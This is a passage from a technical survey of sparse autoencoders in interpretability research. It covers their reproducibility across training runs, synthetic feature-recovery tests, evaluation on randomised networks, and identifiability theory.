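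In the largest study of this kind, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, about half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. Removing stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

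Stability depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (each latent learns its own threshold) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the most reproducible SAEs reconstruct the activations least well. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies measured agreement differently, which may partly explain the different results. An average over all pairs includes latents that are almost never active, and the ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiment had many such latents.

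Gerasimov and colleagues also found that an individual unstable latent rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the unstable latents of each SAE together covered much the same region of the activation space. As with the rotated SAEs described earlier, different sets of axes can describe the same plane equally well. The researchers built an artificial example with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

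If this is what happens in GPT-2, much of the disagreement is a problem for someone who treats each latent as a unit that the network uses, but not for someone who only wants to know what information the activations contain. Even a latent that appears in every run may not be such a unit, because every run can produce the same error. In Olah's absolute-value experiment, the training objective itself favoured the memorising latent, so repeated training would probably keep producing it.

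Stability does reflect something about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well, so a researcher could not have told from these descriptions alone that the model had learned nothing.

### SAEs of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, and different sizes give different explanations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size yields canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of parts that can't be divided further.

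Moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE is now representing the same thing twice. Tests on SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2, found both kinds of latent, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

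To test whether latents could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each vector using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and the unexplained part of the Einstein vector might be specific to him.

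Sparsity helps explain why large SAEs learn such combined latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. If it has room for nine, it can instead give every combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. The second solution is sparser, but it hides that the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right for every purpose, and advise researchers to try several.

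More recent evidence is more favorable to the idea of basic units. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the dictionary vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the vectors matched. The directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that doesn't use sparsity, had a median match of 1%.

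Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse. A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, apparently because more specific latents had replaced it, but the largest SAEs had an accurate one again. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. This may explain the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs had only about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed up to 128. But the two groups also studied different kinds of model. About 30% of the vectors in the smaller SAEs still had no lasting match, so the results support a common core of latents much better than they support a complete and unique list.

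### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that uniqueness is the wrong goal, because an explanation may only need to predict what a network will do or help people control it, and several explanations can do that. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute involving this response. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions activate normally dormant pathways, as the parasite features in the previous section do, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found this way still let people predict and manipulate the model.

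Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can use either of two separate groups of neurons, and needn't care which one the model normally uses. But Paulo and Belrose mention the more ambitious hope that listing all of a model's features might let people verify that it will never lie. For that purpose, an SAE that misses latents found in another training run is a serious problem. Song and colleagues similarly argue that exploratory work can start from a single SAE, but claims about safety need some measure of how much would change if the training were repeated.

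Another response is that several explanations can be true together, as a city can have both a street map and a map of its underground lines. Méloux and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification, but they don't entirely succeed. The neuron with three levels of activation supports both "not both" and XOR because the method allows each neuron only two values. A description with three values would include both labels and remove the conflict.

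They also compare the situation to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. This example is reassuring because physicists can usually translate one version into the other, much as they can convert between two sets of axes for the same plane. No such translation makes insertion sort and merge sort the same process, since the two programs hold different lists halfway through. It is therefore useful to ask whether two rival explanations predict different results for any experiment on the network's internals.

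If the explanations do disagree, stricter criteria may rule one out. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough, because choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out. They also suggest testing it against several criteria at once. They admit that the constraints needed to single out one explanation might be unrealistic.

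Stricter tests can be useful even when they don't identify a unique explanation. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons also had a similar effect on new questions. Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. This second test gave no evidence that the neurons store facts about particular capitals, which the zeroing results alone might have suggested.

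## If a method can express the right answer, does training find it?

When two training runs produce different SAEs, at least one may be wrong, but in an ordinary language model nobody can tell which because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial activations from features they chose, or by training a network whose units they know in advance. If they also give the SAE enough latents to represent every feature, it can express the right answer. If it still learns a different one, training has failed to find an answer that the SAE could express.

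### Why the search is hard

An SAE has to learn a dictionary and, at the same time, work out which few dictionary vectors make up each activation, and at what levels. If the dictionary has 3,200 vectors and 20 are active at a time, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible combinations of vectors for each activation.

No known algorithm avoids this problem in every case. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary that represents a set of data as sparsely as possible is NP-hard, and that even coming within a large factor of the best sparsity is hard. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives another proof of NP-hardness, along with an algorithm that, under mild assumptions, always approaches a point where small changes to the dictionary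 no longer help. SAE training also works by small changes, and it can stop at such a point, far from the best dictionary.

These are worst-case results, and many cases are easier. An algorithm that already has the right dictionary can recover the exact levels if the activations have enough dimensions. With N features, of which K are active, the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly as K·ln(N/K). For 512 features with 5 active, that is about 23, up to a constant factor.

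But such algorithms usually take many steps for each activation, while an SAE's encoder takes only one, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-step ReLU encoder can't always find the right levels, even when a slower method could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because an SAE amortises the search, meaning that it learns one quick rule for all activations instead of searching separately for each.

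A small example shows why the gap exists. Take three features whose vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let at most two be active at once. When only feature A is active, at level 1, the encoder's matrix must produce 1 for A's latent and zero or less for the others, which ReLU then sets to zero. The same goes for B. Now activate both. Because the multiplication is linear, the number for A's latent is the sum of what it was in the two separate cases, which is 1 plus something that is zero or less. It has to be 1 again, so that something must have been exactly zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that the matrix must turn the three feature vectors into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But the three vectors add up to zero, so their outputs must also add up to zero, and these add up to (1, 1, 1). No matrix can do this. (Offsets don't help if features can be active at any level.)

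If the encoder uses the three feature vectors as its input weights, it gives the right levels when only one feature is active. When two are active, it gives each a level of 0.5 instead of 1. A slower method could compute how far the reconstruction falls short of the activation and correct the levels.

The theorem shows that the gap is above zero but not how large it is. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial activations with 8 dimensions, built from 16 features with 3 active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, the correlation between estimated and true levels was nearly 10% higher for an encoder with an extra hidden layer than for the SAE. Optimising the levels separately for each activation did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, a many-step method beat the SAE by about 10% on both the levels and the dictionary. A weak encoder can therefore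 make the dictionary worse too, because training fits the dictionary to the encoder's levels.

The gap comes partly from the encoder's limited capacity and partly from inadequate training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap disappears only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

On GPT-2, a more powerful encoder reduced O'Neill and colleagues' reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051 with about the same number of active latents, and these were about as easy to interpret as the SAE's. But in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a case where extra power was harmful. They tested matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and looks for the latent that best fits what remains. On artificial activations, it improved the reconstruction without learning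 the true features, by exploiting small overlaps between features that aren't perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder because of a similar worry.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether training finds the right answer. The researchers chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. They made each activation by adding up about 20 randomly selected features, each scaled by a random positive amount. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents, set to use about 20 at a time. Every SAE could therefore represent the true dictionary, and the researchers had supplied the dictionary's size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network.

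They compared four popular designs, which differ mainly in how they restrict the active latents:

- TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch of activations, so some can use more and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first latents have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own.

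A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary vector was above 0.8. For comparison, the closest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. Yet all three methods had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many people would consider reasonably successful.

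That score is less impressive than it looks, because 3,200 vectors cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. By a rough calculation, even a random dictionary could explain about 90% of the variance if matching pursuit selected 20 vectors for each activation. An SAE's one-step encoder would select vectors less well, but many wrong dictionaries could still reconstruct the activations tolerably. The sparsity limit was much more restrictive in the earlier example with 512 dimensions.

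TopK's success rules out some explanations for why the other designs failed. The activations must have contained enough information to determine the features, or TopK could not have found them. TopK also has a one-step encoder, so the amortisation gap did not prevent it from learning the right dictionary. It remains unclear whether the other designs got stuck before reaching the true features or whether their objectives favoured wrong ones, as with Olah's memorising transcoder.

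Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. If so, the limit helped even though it didn't match their data. TopK always used 20 features, while the number actually active varied, mostly between about 11 and 29. BatchTopK's looser rule describes such data more accurately, but it led to a far worse dictionary. Only the most rigid rule found the right answer, so a more flexible method won't necessarily get closer to the truth.

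### Why rare features are lost

In real networks, some features are much more common than others. In a second version of the test, the most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

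Most of this happens because the training objective averages the squared error over all activations, so a latent that captures a feature reduces the error roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurs. Learning the most common feature reduced the error about 20,000 times as much as learning the rarest. A latent that has started to move towards a rare feature is also pulled further that way only when the feature appears, while every other activation pulls it towards something more common.

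The average error reveals little in this test because some features are much more common than others. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarer 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Averaging also let a narrow spike go unnoticed in Grohs and Voigtlaender's work. The small effect of rare features on the error fits Song and colleagues' finding that the rarest latents were the least consistent between training runs.

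### Was the test too hard?

The test is probably more crowded than a real network. With N = 3,200 features and K = 20 active, K·ln(N/K) is about 101, slightly more than the activations' 100 dimensions. Even with the true dictionary, recovering the features' exact levels would be close to impossible for many activations.

Ordinary SAEs do well in easier conditions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about 5 active at a time. SAEs with enough latents recovered the features almost perfectly for a suitable range of sparsity penalties. Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier tests like this were too easy because they had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while researchers often give SAEs 32 or more latents per dimension.

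SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built, lies between these extremes. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Many of the features are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", where a narrower feature can be active only if the broader one is. None of the SAE designs they tested was perfect, but they recommend using SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. An SAE that small can't represent all 16,384 features, so missing features don't necessarily show that training went wrong.

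Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs, and its explained variance was also higher. Matryoshka came last. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include plain TopK, Matryoshka matched the true features best, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. The two groups used different training settings and measured similarity differently. TopK's advantage is therefore good evidence that assumptions matter, but not that TopK is the best design for every kind of data.

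### A language model with known units

Random vectors may be a poor imitation of what a language model represents. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried to keep the known answer and still use real text. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but allows only the 8 most active to contribute for each token:

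MLP(x) = V_out·TopK(ReLU(V_in·x))

The output is therefore always a sum of at most 8 vectors from a list of 8,192, which is the structure an SAE assumes. The researchers trained an SAE on the outputs of the third layer's MLP, and a transcoder on the same MLP. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, so either could have used the true vectors as its dictionary.

For each neuron, they found the dictionary vector most similar to the neuron's output vector, then averaged these similarities across neurons. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, while random directions would score about 0.23. The SAE had clearly learned something about the neurons but was far from recovering them, even though its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038. Changing the number of active latents to 4 or 16, or switching to BatchTopK or Matryoshka, never raised its score above 0.469. The transcoder beat the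 SAE in every setting.

The transcoder also failed to copy the MLP exactly, although it could have, since both use the same formula. Its input weights had an average similarity of only 0.564 to the neurons' input weights. This agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment on Gemma, in which a new MLP of the same size learned to imitate the original without recovering all of its neurons.

The SAE scores low even though it receives the very vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict that vector from the MLP's input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina suggest that having to imitate the whole computation rules out convenient but wrong features that are good enough for reconstruction. The amortisation gap may also contribute. The MLP works out which neurons are active by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a transcoder can do the same in one step. An SAE has to infer the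 active neurons from the sum of up to 8 vectors in 256 dimensions, which a one-step encoder generally can't do perfectly.

### Are neurons the right standard?

The scores matter only if the model's neurons are the units that an interpretation should find. It is reasonable to expect a transcoder to find them, because this layer computes its output by adding up the contributions of a few neurons.

The case is weaker for an SAE, which only describes what the activations contain. Suppose two neurons are always active together, and later layers respond only to their sum. A single latent for the sum would be a sensible description. But if the two neurons' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the latent's similarity to each is only 0.71, so it would be counted as failing to recover either neuron.

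There is some evidence that the individual neurons are meaningful. The researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing. The researchers also examined 20 neurons by hand, and all of them responded to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story. Some were very narrow. One responded to "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and it is hard to say whether that is a complete feature or a fragment of a larger one.

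Deleting neurons gives more direct evidence. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Keeping 11 MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved about 95% of that probability. The researchers tested 16 such sentences and reached the same level for 15 of them with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. So small groups of neurons can do recognisable jobs in this model. But this is a tiny model that writes children's stories, and its features may be unusually simple because its designers forced it to use few neurons at a time.

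### Would the usual scores reveal a failure?

In a real language model, researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with the model's true features, so they use indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that these scores would not expose a bad dictionary, partly because of how one JumpReLU SAE changed during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its dictionary vectors still pointed close to their random starting directions. Much of the improvement had come from learning how to use nearly random vectors.

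To test this, they trained SAEs with part of the learning restricted. In one version, the random dictionary stayed fixed and only the encoder could change. In another, the input weights stayed random, but the dictionary and the thresholds could change. In a third, the dictionary vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B.

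Besides explained variance, they used three common tests. The interpretability test is the same kind of description test used for the Sparse Transformer's neurons. The probing test measures how accurately a concept, such as whether a review is positive, can be predicted from the single latent that best indicates it. The editing test replaces some of the latents for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks that the model now places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language.

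These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary stays near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random input weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose dictionary stayed near its random start scored 0.88 for interpretability, almost the same as the fully trained SAE's 0.90. Even with random input weights, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. One restricted SAE had a latent that seemed to represent words expressing kindness and positive traits, the kind of example researchers often present as evidence of success. These results weaken part of the case for the Sparse Transformer's neurons, because the neurons' 86.6% comes from the same kind of test.

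### How random are the baselines?

The restricted SAEs are only partly random. An SAE with a random dictionary still has a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents are active, so a latent can score well if its encoder has learned to detect a real concept, even if its dictionary vector is arbitrary. The researchers also helped the random dictionary in the table by drawing its vectors to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations. With completely random directions, its explained variance was 0.430.

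The rule that vectors must stay near their starting points also leaves them a lot of freedom. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random feature direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting vector, so the dictionary can't contain close copies of such features. But a vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. This SAE may have learned rough versions of many features. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible resemblance to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing fell only to 0.637 and editing only to 0.681.

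Even a useless SAE should score about 0.5 on both tests. Guessing gives 0.5 for probing, and an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5 for editing, because that score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. One restricted SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that layer, the editing test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. The random dictionary's editing score of 0.554 in the table above is not far above that of an edit that does nothing, so the test did show to some extent that the dictionary was poor.

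Across the three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. The claim in the paper's abstract that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones is therefore an exaggeration. But the more modest conclusion, that a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found a network's features, is well supported. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend that anyone proposing a new design compare it with restricted versions of itself.

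Restricted versions of TopK also did nearly as well as fully trained TopK on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues go too far in inferring that TopK's success with artificial features does not carry over to real language models. If these tests can't show that an SAE has missed the features, they can't show that TopK has. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out, researchers can check whether a score reflects an SAE's true quality only on artificial activations, where they can calculate that quality.

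### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals in each table of weights. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and in another they randomised those too. They also used the models as they were before training. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so an SAE can't find learned concepts in it.

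The SAEs nevertheless got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained and randomised models. In the largest model, the interpretability scores overlapped. Those scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the test does not give high scores to everything. The similarity between trained and randomised models was weaker in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

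A random network can still contain something for an SAE to find. It gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and much of that information survives in later layers. Suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of feature vectors, x = D·z, where z holds the levels. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes

W·x = (W·D)·z

which is a sum with the same levels and new feature vectors. In the randomised versions of the largest model, the SAEs found latents for single words such as "small" and "tasks". These are easy to describe, so they get good scores. They may even be right, since the identity of the current word is one of the few things that an untrained network represents. On this reading, the SAE succeeded at the task it was given, and the mistake would be to treat its high score as evidence that the network had learned the concept.

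One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the automated scoring partly explained them. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random networks.

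A different measurement did distinguish trained language models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, while in randomised models most latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. In the randomised versions of the largest model, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to be hard to describe. Only the trained version had some that were easy to describe.

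## When is there only one answer to find?

Even a perfect search can't settle on the right explanation if several fit the activations equally well. Suppose a dictionary has three vectors in a plane: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which points halfway between them. If two latents can be active at once, the activation (2, 1) has two exact explanations:

(2, 1) = 2·e₁ + e₂

(2, 1) = e₁ + √2·d

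An activation's code is the full list of the latents' levels for that activation. The codes here are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, √2). Each has two active latents and no error, so even someone who knew the true dictionary could not tell which code was right. A penalty on the sum of the levels would select (1, 0, √2), because its levels add up to about 2.41 and those in (2, 1, 0) add up to 3. But it would select that code, which includes d, whether or not the network used d.

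### Conditions on the dictionary

The ambiguity exists because d is a combination of e₁ and e₂. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its vectors in which one is a combination of the others, so here it is three. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active latents. If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the corresponding vectors, weighted by those entries, would sum to zero. This is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. In the example, the difference is (1, 1, −√2), and e₁ + e₂ − √2·d is zero. The same dictionary would be unambiguous if only one latent could be active at a time, because its spark of three is greater than two.

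Random vectors almost certainly have a large enough spark when activations have at least 2k dimensions, so 512 dimensions would be enough for 32 active latents. But learned dictionaries aren't random. If an SAE has latents for blue things, for squares and for blue squares, and the vector for blue squares points along the sum of the other two, the spark is three no matter how many dimensions there are.

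A large spark is also not enough when reconstructions are imperfect. Tilt d slightly out of the plane, so that it points along (1, 1, 0.1). The three vectors are now independent, but the two codes, with the level of d barely changed, produce (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0.1). An SAE whose error is 5% of the activation's length could use either. The restricted isometry property rules out such near misses by requiring that

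(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖D·z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. Here D is the dictionary, ‖z‖ is the length of z, and δ is a number below 1. If this holds for differences between codes, which have up to 2k nonzero entries, then codes that are far apart always give activations that are noticeably different. The original three vectors fail the test because (1, 1, −√2) has a squared length of 4 and D turns it into zero.

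Nobody can check this property directly for a large dictionary. A dictionary with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at once, has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 latents to examine.

### Learning the dictionary as well

With a real network, researchers have to find the dictionary and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this problem can also have a single answer. Suppose that a true dictionary with a spark above 2k generated the data, with at most k vectors active at a time, and that the data include enough examples of every possible combination. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k active vectors must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its vectors.

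When k = 1, every activation is a multiple of a single true vector, so a rival dictionary must contain a vector along each true direction. These directions all differ, so each requires a separate vector. The rival dictionary therefore contains the same directions, possibly in a different order, with no vectors left over.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's result requires k + 1 random examples of each combination. With 3,200 features and 20 active, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test, that is about 10⁵³ activations. TopK succeeded in that test with far fewer, so this number is sufficient but far from necessary.

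The other conditions are harder to dismiss. The spark, the number of features and their sparsity are all unknown for a real network. Researchers can check whether the reconstruction is exact, and for SAEs on language models it never is. The condition on size matters too, because spare latents allowed Song and colleagues' SAEs to learn different features from one another.

### Why unrestricted flexibility destroys uniqueness

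An SAE can only add up dictionary vectors. Replacing that sum with a universal approximator could let the method express far more, but statisticians showed long ago that the answer would then not be unique.

They studied independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources don't follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the answer is unique up to order and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a review, explains what goes wrong if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. For any two measurements x₁ and x₂, one can define

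g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

which is the probability that x₂ falls below ξ₂ when x₁ equals ξ₁. The mathematician Georges Darmois published this construction in the early 1950s.

Suppose we record people's heights and weights, and define each person's relative weight as the share of people of the same height who weigh less. Relative weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. Height and relative weight could therefore be the two independent sources of the data. But weight and relative height would fit just as well, and so would a pair built the same way from almost any mixture of height and weight. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. According to *Foundations of Independent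 Component Analysis* (2026), extra structure is needed to make the sources identifiable.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result about disentanglement, which aims to represent each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position, with its own number in a model. For any set of independent factors that generated the data, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which each factor depends on all the original ones. For example, rotating two independent Gaussian factors with the same spread can produce such a set. No method can therefore distinguish the original factors from these mixtures using only the data.

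They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors. They leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure.

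### What restores uniqueness

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that non-linear ICA can have a unique answer, apart from harmless changes, if each measurement comes with another observed variable, such as the time, that affects the sources' distributions. Suppose the heights and weights come from many countries. A person's relative weight, calculated from everyone together, will usually not be independent of height within each country, which rules out most of the false answers. One version of the theorem requires more groups (here, countries) than the data have dimensions, and the groups must differ enough.

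Interpretability researchers could use the language or the subject of a text as the extra variable. The theorem would still require features to be independent once that variable is known, and features such as "dog" and "golden retriever" are not. Most of these results also assume at least as many measurements as sources, but networks seem to have more features than neurons.

Limits on the mixing function can also restore uniqueness. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does this by requiring sparse connections between sources and measurements. An SAE is sparse in a different way. It limits how many latents are active for one input but lets each of them affect every number in the activation. A limit can also be too strict. The 2023 review notes that if the mixing function may not change any distances, even locally, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which rules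 out non-linear mixing.

An SAE's restrictions can produce a unique answer that is wrong, because they rest on strong assumptions about how a network represents concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these assumptions for different designs. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat cut can separate the activations that contain a concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts point in different directions and that each needs the same number of dimensions. Some language models seem to break these assumptions, for example by arranging the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In experiments, the SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions.

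Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish repeatability from correctness. A method has statistical identifiability if every training run gives the same result, up to some simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if that result also matches the variables that produced the data. If those variables were weight and relative height, a program that always chose height and relative weight would be repeatable but wrong. Training twice can measure only repeatability. Theorems about correctness rely on assumptions that may be impossible to check. One well-known theorem needs a condition that the paper calls "impossible to validate in practice" without the true factors.

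### Making SAEs repeatable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, aim only for repeatability. They want two SAEs trained on the same data to have nearly the same dictionaries and give nearly the same code to each activation, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

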